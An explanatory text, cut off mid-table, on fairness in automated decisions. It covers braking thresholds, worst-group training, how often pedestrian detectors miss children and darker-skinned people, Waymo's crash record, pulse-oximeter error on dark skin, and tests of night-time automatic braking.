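The best threshold for braking follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let c_M be the cost of missing a person and c_F the cost of a false stop, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability that someone is ahead is P, driving on has an expected cost of P × c_M, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − P) × c_F. Braking is the better choice when

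P × c_M > (1 − P) × c_F,

which rearranges to

P > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false stop, the car should brake whenever the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. Nine is only an illustration, and anyone comparing a death with a jolt will want a much larger ratio and therefore a much lower threshold.

The formula can also be used to work out, from a given threshold, how much worse one kind of error is judged to be than the other. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) uses the example of prescribing chemotherapy, where a threshold of 20 percent means judging an undetected cancer to be four times as bad as needless treatment.

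A single threshold can imply different trade-offs for different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a threshold rule produces the best decision for each person if each kind of error is equally bad for everyone and the estimated risks equal the true ones. Suppose the first condition holds, but the model's scores for one group are a quarter of the true probabilities. The car still brakes when the score passes 10 percent, but by then the true probability for this group is 40 percent. With accurate scores, a 40 percent threshold would make sense only if a miss were 1.5 times as bad as a false stop, because 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4, whereas a 10 percent threshold implies that a miss is 9 times as bad. The car therefore implicitly treats missing someone in this group as a sixth as bad as missing anyone else (1.5 ÷ 9).

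The harm occurs when the true probability that a person from this group is ahead is between 10 and 40 percent. Take 1,000 moments when it is 30 percent. The car drives on every time, which results in 300 misses. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false stop, those misses are as bad as 2,700 false stops. Braking every time would have caused only 700.

Labelling can produce this error. If labellers mark only one in four of the people in a group and leave the others as background, a model that reproduces the labels will output a quarter of the true probability. Test data with the same omissions would make those scores look accurate. A developer who discovered the problem could lower the threshold for that group to 2.5 percent, but the car would need a way to detect that the faint shape ahead might be someone from that group.

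The mix of examples can also shift the trade-off. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a theorem on how to adjust the proportion of negative examples, here pictures of empty road, to reflect how serious each kind of error is. Discarding eight of every nine such pictures multiplies the odds of a person in the data by nine, so a system trained on the rest would estimate a true probability of 10 percent as 50 percent. Someone who deletes empty-road footage to save storage could therefore make a car more cautious without changing the threshold. The paper adds that changing the mix has little effect in practice for some standard learning methods.

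Recent experiments suggest that thresholds deserve as much attention as training. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied models that answer with a list of possible labels, which should include the right one 90 percent of the time. One model had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which waterbirds nearly always appear over water. With a single threshold for all groups, its lists included the right answer for 89 percent of all images but only 51 percent of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap without retraining. It did so by making the lists for waterbirds on land longer, and a list that names both kinds of bird always includes the right answer. The equivalent for a car would be stopping more often when it doesn't need to.

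### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also change what training minimizes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) minimize the largest group error instead of the average error. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it during training when that group's error is high. A group's influence then depends on how badly the model does on it rather than on the group's size.

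This barely worked at first, because large neural networks can fit their training examples almost perfectly, including the rare ones, which leaves no worst group to improve. They may still fail on new examples from a rare group because they memorised the few they saw. In the bird dataset, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. The gains were considerable once Sagawa and colleagues kept the models from fitting the training data so closely, either by stopping training early or by penalising large values inside the network.

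| Task | Average accuracy: ordinary training | Average accuracy: worst-group training | Worst group's accuracy: ordinary training | Worst group's accuracy: worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

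Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The method also needs to know which group each training example belongs to, so it cannot help a group that nobody thought to label. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this requirement by giving more weight to examples with high error. Their method protects any group above a certain size, but the developer has to guess that size.

Hashimoto and colleagues present their approach as an application of philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which calls for maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group. They treat accuracy as a resource to distribute. The analogy is loose because Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and by the worst off he meant people with the poorest prospects in life. The group that a detector misses most often might be well-off people who wear dark coats.

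A group can also have the highest error because its cases are inherently hard to predict. Training would then sacrifice accuracy on everyone else to try to reduce an error that can't go much lower. The problem is worse when developers don't know who belongs to which group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that the "least advantaged" may then be mostly the cases the model got wrong. Some of those cases may have bad labels. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) proposes comparing how far each group has moved from its own baseline towards the best result achievable for it, and maximizing the smallest of these improvements. A group with a high minimum error would no longer dominate training, although someone would have to estimate that minimum.

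*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) later found that balancing the groups, by discarding or reweighting examples, did about as well as specialised methods such as worst-group training. Sagawa and colleagues had seen a similar kind of reweighting fail on the sentence task, so the result may depend on how the groups are balanced. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels mattered more for choosing among finished models than for training them, which suggests labelling a test set first if money is short.

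Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. The algorithms helped with only some kinds of difference between groups, and improving accuracy for the worst-performing group made other important measures worse. After a large study of health records, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, concluded that improving on standard practice for groups of patients may require more informative data or less noise. This is consistent with experiments by Rolf and colleagues, in which reweighting and worst-group training helped most when a group had very few examples, and less once the data had a good mix of groups.

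### Is it fair to count each person once?

Using the average is defensible because it counts each person once, so a missed child adds as much to R as a missed adult. Departing from the average can mean missing more people. Suppose a team can either halve the children's miss rate in the earlier example or lower the adults' by one full point. The first option finds 130 more children and the second finds 195 more adults. A team that minimizes the worst group's error will choose the first, leaving 65 more people undetected.

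But training averages error over examples, and the examples may not match the people a car will meet. If children were 12 percent of the people at crossings but 3 percent of those in the data, then relative to the people at crossings, each child would count for 3/12, or 0.25, and each adult for 97/88, or about 1.1. A child would have less than a quarter of an adult's weight. Anyone who defends the average because it counts people equally should object to this. Multiplying the weight of every child's example by four and slightly reducing the adults' would make children and adults count equally, but Rolf and colleagues warn that when a group is severely underrepresented, such weights make the estimate of error unreliable, because so much depends on a few examples.

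Counting people equally also leaves out how risk is distributed among them. Halving the children's miss rate lowers each child's risk of being missed by 22 percentage points, while finding the same number of additional adults lowers each adult's risk by 0.66 points. Someone who cares only about the number of people found will be indifferent between the two, but many people would favour the children, who start with the higher risk and would each gain more. They may disagree about how many additional missed adults to accept in exchange.

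Often there is no such trade-off. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) observes that even when a tool's scores are accurate, people may complain that it exposes them to a higher risk of error than necessary. If children's risk is high because the detector was trained on few examples of children, collecting more will often lower the average risk as well, so counting each person once also gives a reason to collect them. If the risk is high because children appear small in the camera's images, the complaint is about the choice of camera, and more pictures from the same camera may not resolve it.

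## Do driving systems miss some pedestrians more often than others?

Researchers take street images in which pedestrians are already marked with boxes, label each pedestrian's age, sex or skin tone, and compare how often a detector misses each group. A pedestrian usually counts as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the marked box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The main studies agree that detectors miss children more often than adults. The best-known result on skin tone changed after the press had reported it.

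### The first two studies

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the people in a set of urban photographs as children or adults and as male or female, and used the published results of 33 detectors to compare how often they missed each group. Twenty-seven detectors missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. For those 24, the miss rate for children was on average 7 percentage points higher than for adults, or about 1.4 times as high. Most detectors also missed women more often than men, but the average difference was 1 percentage point and could be due to chance.

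The test was small: only 7 percent of the 589 people were children, or about 41, so a gap of 7 points amounts to roughly three children. All 24 detectors were tested on the same children. If a few of those children were in awkward positions, most detectors would have missed them, so the agreement among detectors is weaker evidence than it seems. The photographs also didn't show driving situations.

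In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) classified pedestrians in BDD100K by skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how easily it burns in the sun. They grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. They meant to label everyone, but even a single annotator gave different answers for the same small figure on different occasions, so they kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians for the main test.

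They scored eight detectors by average precision, and the result depended heavily on how much overlap they required.

| Required overlap | People included | Score, lighter-skinned | Score, darker-skinned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | all | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | all | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| 50% | nobody partly hidden | 94.9 | 94.8 | 0.1 |
| 75% | nobody partly hidden | 74.6 | 62.1 | 12.5 |

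To see what the stricter test measures, suppose a detector draws a box of the right size but too far to one side. If the box is off by a fraction s of its width, the overlap is

(1 − s) / (1 + s).

This overlap drops below 75 percent when the box is off by more than a seventh of its width, and below 50 percent when it is off by more than a third. For a person 60 centimetres across, those shifts are about 9 and 20 centimetres. Nearly all of the 11-point gap therefore comes from poorly fitted boxes rather than from people the detectors failed to find. A badly placed box can still cause harm, since a car may use it to estimate where someone is, but the person has at least been detected.

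Wilson and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. Removing partly hidden people made the gap slightly larger. They also separated day from night, using a detector trained on BDD100K itself. Its gap was 5.5 points by day, close to the 6.3 points for all hours. At night it did better on darker-skinned people, scoring 53.2 against 41.7 for lighter-skinned people, but the night sample contained only 15 darker-skinned people. Because lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by about 3.5 to 1, they also gave darker-skinned people more weight in training. Tripling the weight narrowed the gap from 6.3 to 5.1 points and raised the scores of both groups.

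The gap survived these checks, but the small sample is a bigger problem. The researchers conservatively estimated that a score based on 100 people could be off by as much as 17 points, which is more than the whole gap. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians, all large in the image, and the researchers knew of no academic dataset with that many. They were somewhat reassured to see the same pattern in the larger set of training images.

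### The revised figure for skin tone

Li and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. Four are general-purpose detectors that also find cars and traffic lights, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. Two annotators labelled the age and sex of people in the "reasonable" subset, who appear fairly large in the image and are mostly visible, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. For skin tone, the study used existing labels for 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people in BDD100K, the same numbers Wilson and colleagues had labelled in its training images.

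In the first version of the study, the detectors missed 38.58 percent of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.05 percent of lighter-skinned ones, a gap of 7.52 points. King's College London, where one of the researchers worked, announced the result in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), and named the shortage of darker-skinned people in training images as a major cause. News outlets repeated the figure.

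A later version, titled *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, reports an average skin-tone gap of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The direction is also reversed, with detectors missing lighter-skinned people slightly more often. The gap between children and adults changed little, from 19.67 points in the first version to 20.14 in the later one.

The results for individual detectors show where the first figure came from.

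| Detector | Lighter-skinned missed, first version | Darker-skinned missed, first version | Children missed, first version | Children missed, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.08% | 38.78% | 52.96% | 42.47% |
| RetinaNet | 10.76% | 38.78% | 48.90% | 44.33% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.72% | 4.31% | 28.26% | 26.06% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.35% | 3.68% | 30.80% | 26.57% |
| ALFNet | 42.55% | 43.98% | 53.47% | 53.47% |
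| CSP | 61.38% | 64.77% | 50.42% | 50.42% |
| MGAN | 52.94% | 54.88% | 46.53% | 46.53% |
| PRNet | 59.65% | 59.44% | 61.25% | 61.25% |
| Average | 31.05% | 38.58% | 46.57% | 43.89% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet account for 7.34 points of the 7.52-point gap. The other six detectors had an average gap of about a quarter of a point. YOLOX and RetinaNet also missed exactly the same share of darker-skinned people, 38.78 percent (306 of 789). Two different designs are unlikely to match exactly by chance, so a fault in processing the results seems more likely, though this is a guess. In the revised results, both detectors miss between 2 and 5 percent of darker-skinned people, depending on the contrast of the image. The revision also lowered the miss rates for children for all four general-purpose detectors, but the rates for the four specialised detectors stayed the same to two decimal places.

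The earlier conclusion still appears in some sources. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* still lists "significant bias across different age and skin tone groups" as a finding, just before giving the gap as 0.44 points. The text of the King's College London release includes no correction. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) misreports the older study, by Wilson and colleagues, citing it for a 2.8 percent lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. The 2.8-point gap was for all hours, averaged over several overlap requirements, and at night precision was higher for darker-skinned people.

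With the correction, the two studies of skin tone agree fairly well. When 50 percent overlap is enough to count as a detection, Wilson and colleagues find a gap of 0.6 points in one direction and Li and colleagues find 0.44 in the other. Neither result rules out a modest difference, because samples of 2,724 and 789 leave a margin of error of between three and four points either way for a detector that misses 30 percent of people. Both studies also rely on one American dataset and test only people who appear large in the image. This excludes darker-skinned people far away on unlit roads, whom many would expect to be at most risk.

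### Why do detectors miss children?

The gap for children is much larger and more consistent, and the most obvious explanation is their size. Li and colleagues found that the bounding boxes around children tend to be small, as do those around the pedestrians that all the detectors missed. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Comparing children with adults who look equally tall in the image would be a better test, but neither Brandão nor Li and colleagues did that. Both studies excluded the smallest figures, so they measured the gap without the hardest cases.

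Pose may also affect whether a pedestrian is detected. Brandão suggested that children may be harder to detect because they run, play and bend down to pick things up. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested pose on a much larger scale, with eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using labelled joint positions to work out how each person was standing. On average, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs held close together than for people whose legs were apart or bent, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with a bent one. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away, which is worrying because drivers usually see people crossing the road from the side.

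When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on figures at least 110 pixels tall, every gap kept its direction and none changed by more than about 1.4 points. Pose therefore matters separately from size. It probably doesn't explain why detectors miss children, though. The dataset has no age labels, but if children do run and bend more than adults, these results suggest that their poses should make them easier to find. (A child sitting on the kerb may be another matter.)

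Being partly hidden has a larger effect. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose. A parked car hides the legs first, and it hides more of a child than of an adult. But Li and colleagues tested only people who were mostly visible, so this can't explain much of the 20-point gap they found between children and adults, and on a real street it would widen that gap.

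The gap between children and adults is wider in the dark, but it also exists in daylight. In the revised results, detectors missed children 22.45 percentage points more often than adults by day and 25.48 points more often at night, although the night images contained only about 70 children. At night, detectors also missed women 3.37 points more often than men. In the first version, the night-time gap between women and men was 3.50 points, while the daytime gap was only 0.12 points and in women's favour. If women's smaller average height were the whole cause, detectors should also miss women more often by day. Clothing might be part of the cause, but these studies did not test it.

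The remaining possible explanation is that children are scarce in the training data. Li and colleagues checked whether an imbalance in the data affected their result by discarding up to 80 percent of the adults, and the gap persisted. But they discarded adults from the test images after training, which can't change how well a detector finds children. The children's miss rates are identical in every column of their results. To test the explanation, researchers would need to train the same detector with more and fewer children and compare the results.

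The pose study offers some indirect evidence that scarcity in the training data is not a general explanation for missed pedestrians. Only a quarter of the people in its images had a bent elbow, yet detectors found them more reliably than the rest. Of the three orientations, people facing away from the camera were the least common and the easiest to find. These shares come from the test images, but the training images were probably similar. Training a general-purpose detector further on CityPersons, a pedestrian dataset, had mixed effects. At the strictest confidence setting, it reduced the gap between leg positions from 12.6 to 6.8 points but increased the gap between side and rear views from 7.7 to 11.5.

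Small size is therefore the best-supported explanation for why driving systems miss children more often than adults, and darkness widens the gap. It remains unknown how much adding data on children would help.

### Is a gap caused by small bodies a moral matter?

One could argue that if size explains the gap, ethics has little to do with it. The gap would then reflect a limit of cameras rather than a judgment about children, since a detector that misses small figures will also miss short adults.

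But engineers know how tall children are before they choose a camera, and a car can make up for poor sight by driving more slowly. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and a constant braking rate a, needs a distance of

v × t + v² / (2a)

to stop. Suppose its detector reliably finds adults from 30 metres away, but finds children half as tall only from 15 metres. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car can stop within 30 metres from about 62 kilometres per hour, but within 15 metres only from about 41. At 50 kilometres per hour it can stop for any adult at the distance where it first detects them, but not for every child. An operator that chooses 50 saves its passengers some time and leaves the added risk with children. The children's height is a given, but the speed is a choice, and it implies some rate of exchange between passengers'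 minutes and children's safety.

This argument has limits, because some things on the road will always be harder to see than others, and a car that slowed down enough for all of them would hardly move. The numbers are also only an illustration, since another sensor may detect the child sooner. It is more reasonable to expect cars to slow down where children are likely to be, as people expect human drivers to do near a school. An operator that knew about the gap and did not take even this precaution could not easily blame the camera for a collision.

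The gap in miss rates is also a poor guide to choosing a detector. Brandão argues that the choice means trading some people's safety against others', but notes that this trade-off is sometimes absent. The most accurate detector in Brandão's study missed children almost twice as often as adults, but still found more children than the second most accurate one. Li and colleagues' tests show the same pattern. Faster R-CNN missed 26 percent of children and about 5 percent of adults, while PRNet missed 61 percent of children and about 44 percent of adults. The ratio between the two rates is much smaller for PRNet, but Faster R-CNN is safer for both groups. Its fivefold difference is still a reason for complaint, because it shows how much better a detector can do with adults than with children.

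### What happens on the road

All of these studies tested research detectors on single camera images. Jie Zhang, who worked on the study by Li and colleagues, said in the King's College London release that manufacturers do not disclose their software but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that they have the same problems. That seems too confident, because a company that starts from an open design can still train it on its own data and combine the camera with radar and lidar. Lidar supplies its own light, which should help at night, although a small body still returns fewer points than a large one.

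A car also captures many images of the same person as it approaches. A child who is small or half hidden in one image is usually still small or half hidden in the next, so misses in successive images are not independent. If they were, a detector that misses 44 percent of children would miss a given child in ten images in a row only about once in 3,700 cases. The true chance of missing the child in all ten lies somewhere between 44 percent and 1 in 3,700, and tests on single images don't measure it.

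Crash records are better evidence about the cars themselves. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and been in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so by that estimate its cars had 93 percent fewer. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found a 92 percent reduction.

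Waymo derives the human figure from police reports and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction would still be almost 90 percent. Seven crashes is a small count that an underlying average of anywhere from 3 to 14 could plausibly have produced, but even 14 would be far below the human figure. The comparison is narrower than it may seem, though. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

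An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found smaller but still substantial reductions in crashes. It compared crashes of all kinds over roughly 50 million miles and counted 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90 percent, but it refers to crashes with injuries, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

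Waymo's published tables sort crashes by severity, city and type, but they don't show whether an injured pedestrian was a child, had dark skin or used a wheelchair. For children, the total alone is somewhat reassuring. If a tenth of the pedestrian crashes that human drivers cause injure a child, human drivers would have injured children in about nine of the 93 crashes. Even if all seven of Waymo's crashes had injured a child, that would be slightly fewer. A detector could therefore miss children far more often than adults, and children could still be safer than they are around human drivers.

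The total doesn't show that rarer groups are safer. If one in a hundred of those crashes injured a wheelchair user, human drivers would have about one such crash. If three of Waymo's seven crashes injured wheelchair users, that would suggest that its cars were more dangerous to them than human drivers are, even though the overall reduction would still be 93 percent. But with numbers this small, it would be hard to tell a real danger from bad luck, so a useful breakdown by group would need many more miles of driving or records of near misses.

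Crash counts can also leave out risks to children that have not yet led to an injury. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because a child may step out from behind it. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo recalled its software that December and told NHTSA that it had already finished installing the fix on 17 November.

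In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, from the agency's filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after a software fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and is not a finding against the company. It is unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the buses' signals or recognised them and responded wrongly.

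Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...*. An incident without a collision does not count toward the crash rate, even if a child was about to step out. Better detection of visible children would not make it safe to pass a stopped school bus either, because the rule against passing protects children the bus may be hiding.

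## Do sensors and test instruments measure all bodies equally well?

Inequality can also begin before training, when an instrument measures some bodies less accurately than others. The error then enters every dataset built from the instrument's readings. The best-studied example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying.

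### How a pulse oximeter works

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs red and infrared light in proportions that depend on whether it is carrying oxygen. As Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, explain, the device shines both colours into the finger and measures the light that comes out. The signal has a steady part and a part that varies with each heartbeat. The device combines them into a ratio:

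R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

Blood with less oxygen absorbs more red light, so R rises as oxygen falls. A curve fitted to earlier measurements converts R into a percentage called the oxygen saturation.

The division would cancel out skin colour if melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbed all red light equally. If it blocked half the light, for example, the pulsing and steady parts would both halve and R would stay the same. But the red lamp emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that gets through dark skin is shifted slightly towards longer wavelengths. Oxygen-poor blood absorbs these less, so R rises less than the curve predicts when oxygen falls.

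Putcha and colleagues tested how skin pigment affects oximeter readings using Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and pale skin, so they could compare readings from the same animal's blood. Where the skin was dark, the red signal changed less as oxygen fell. An oximeter with this fault reads too high when oxygen is low, which is when the reading matters most.

### How often oximeters miss low oxygen

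Tobin and Jubran reported in 1990 that oximeters were almost two and a half times less accurate in Black patients, as they recall in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (2022). The problem drew wide attention only during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood taken within ten minutes of each reading. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88 percent when the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92 to 96 percent.

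| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 11.7% (88 of 749 readings) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014 to 2015 | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

The study used patients' stated race in place of their skin tone and included only patients ill enough for doctors to test their arterial blood.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly with an optical instrument in 903 intensive-care patients in England. They tested five models that the National Health Service had given people to use at home during the pandemic. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. Even a difference this small can matter, because the scheme told patients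 to seek help at a reading of 94 or below. When the true saturation was 92 or below, the devices read above 94 in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of cases for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 percent for dark skin, depending on the model.

A small shift can have such a large effect because many patients are close to the cut-off. Suppose that when the true saturation is 92, readings for light-skinned patients follow a bell curve with an average of 92.5 and a standard deviation of 2. About 23 percent of those readings will be above 94. If readings for dark-skinned patients average 1.5 points higher, half of them will be above 94.

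The same upward shift in readings on darker skin spares dark-skinned patients some false alarms. It can even make their readings more accurate, because oximeters tend to read too low when oxygen is plentiful. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that in a study of intensive-care patients in San Francisco, readings were often too low, but less so for darker skin. Oximeters are therefore not always less accurate on dark skin. But with a single cut-off for all patients, they are less likely to flag low oxygen in dark-skinned patients, which endangers those who really are short of oxygen.

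### Treatment and regulation

*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied COVID-19 patients in a large American hospital network. Black patients had 46 percent higher odds than White patients of having their need for treatment missed because an oximeter overestimated their blood oxygen. Among patients of all races, those whose need was initially missed received drugs after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose need was recognised. Their odds of returning to hospital within 30 days were 2.4 times as high, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 4.2.

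They were not significantly more likely to die, although in other hospital records, hidden low oxygen is associated with more deaths. But everyone in this comparison had an arterial blood test, which could reveal the oximeter's mistake. Patients who never had the test may have fared worse.

The international standard for oximeters requires observations from only 10 people and, as Martin and colleagues point out, sets no requirements for skin tone. It judges a device by its overall error, which barely reflected the differences they found. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) recommends testing on at least 150 participants with diverse skin tones and limiting how much the average error may vary between skin tones.

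One of those limits would allow a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, about the largest that Martin and colleagues observed. A device as uneven as the one in the bell-curve example could therefore pass. Van Alstin reported in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters* that the final guidance was due in 2025, but the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page still described it as a draft in June 2026. Even the final guidance would only make recommendations.

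For dark-skinned patients, an imperfect oximeter is still much better than none. But testing more than 10 people is affordable, and the problem has been documented in print since 1990. A standard that still sets no requirements for skin tone is a good example of an implicit judgment about whose lives count.

### From a reading to a risk score

*Impact of ethnicity on the accuracy of measurements of oxygen saturations* notes that many severity scores and decision-making algorithms, including some for pneumonia, use oximeter readings. Putcha and colleagues describe a score for blood clots in the lung that researchers validated with arterial blood tests, which are more accurate, though common online calculators also accept an oximeter reading. Suppose such a score adds a point for saturation below 90 percent. A dark-skinned patient with a true saturation of 88 percent and a reading of 91 would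 not get the point, and would appear to be at lower risk than an equally ill patient with a reading of 89.

A learned score can inherit the error less visibly. A model that predicts who will deteriorate learns what a reading of 92 has meant for past patients. If most of them were White, it will tend to underestimate the danger that the same reading signals in a Black patient. The label may also depend on the oximeter, for example if it records whether a patient "needed oxygen" and nurses decided that from the reading. The test data will then contain the same mistake, and the model will look accurate. (Choosing the wrong thing for a medical score to predict is a separate problem, even when every measurement is right.)

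Models can detect differences between ethnic groups in oximeter readings. In *Bias in vital signs?*, models predicted patients' ethnicity from their heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.72 when saturation was measured by oximeter and 0.60 when it was measured from arterial blood. The effect on a finished model's accuracy may be modest. In *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values*, a neural network that estimates arterial oxygen from oximeter readings had a typical error about 5 percent larger for Black patients than for White patients.

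### Why more records don't help

Among 1,000 readings between 92 and 96 percent from Black patients like those in Michigan, about 117 come from people whose true saturation is below 88 percent. A system given only the fact that a reading is in this range must treat all 1,000 alike. A million more readings would make the figure of 117 more precise but would not show which patients it refers to, so extra examples cannot lower the system's minimum error.

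A hospital could still act on the figure by taking arterial blood from everyone with such a reading. For every 1,000 patients, that would mean 883 needless and often painful punctures to find 117 people. This is worth doing if missing a case is more than about 7.5 times as bad as a needless puncture (883 ÷ 117). For White patients, missing a case would have to be more than about 27 times as bad (964 ÷ 36). If the hospital considers it between 7.5 and 27 times as bad, no single rule will suit both groups.

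Correcting pulse oximeter readings by race would be crude, because skin tone varies widely within races. The gap in average error between races also widens as readings fall, according to *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022), so subtracting a fixed amount for each race would be wrong at most levels. Correcting for skin tone itself makes more sense, but *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes that hospitals don't routinely measure or record it. More patient records from the same hospitals would therefore lack it too. Even if skin tone were recorded, a correction could remove only the average error, not the random scatter around it.

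A different sensor can recover information that the old one lost. A laser emits a much narrower band of wavelengths than an ordinary oximeter's lamp, which should reduce the distortion. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, the bias was no longer evident with lasers, though a pilot is not enough to establish that they eliminate it. One manufacturer, Masimo, says its existing oximeters work well on all skin tones. Sleep Review reports that in Masimo's trial of 50 critically ill patients, the oximeter missed no cases of low oxygen. But with only 50 patients, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 6 percent, and only some of the patients had dark skin.

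*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that estimates blood oxygen from a person's breathing, which radio signals can track, instead of from light shone through the skin. Its estimates for Black and White people were more alike than the oximeter's. However, the model was trained to predict the oximeter's readings. A model that cannot detect skin tone may learn the oximeter's average error and apply it to everyone, so its estimates could be more equal and still be wrong.

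### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Sometimes the sensor may be adequate and the software at fault. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, in which Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 25 miles per hour towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. They varied the road lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Road workers wear strips in a similar pattern because drivers quickly recognise the moving joints as a person.

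The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of 55 trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent of 59. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 trials. The table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed on average before impact when using low beams.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
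| Honda CR-V | 20 lux (recommended) | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux (recommended) | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

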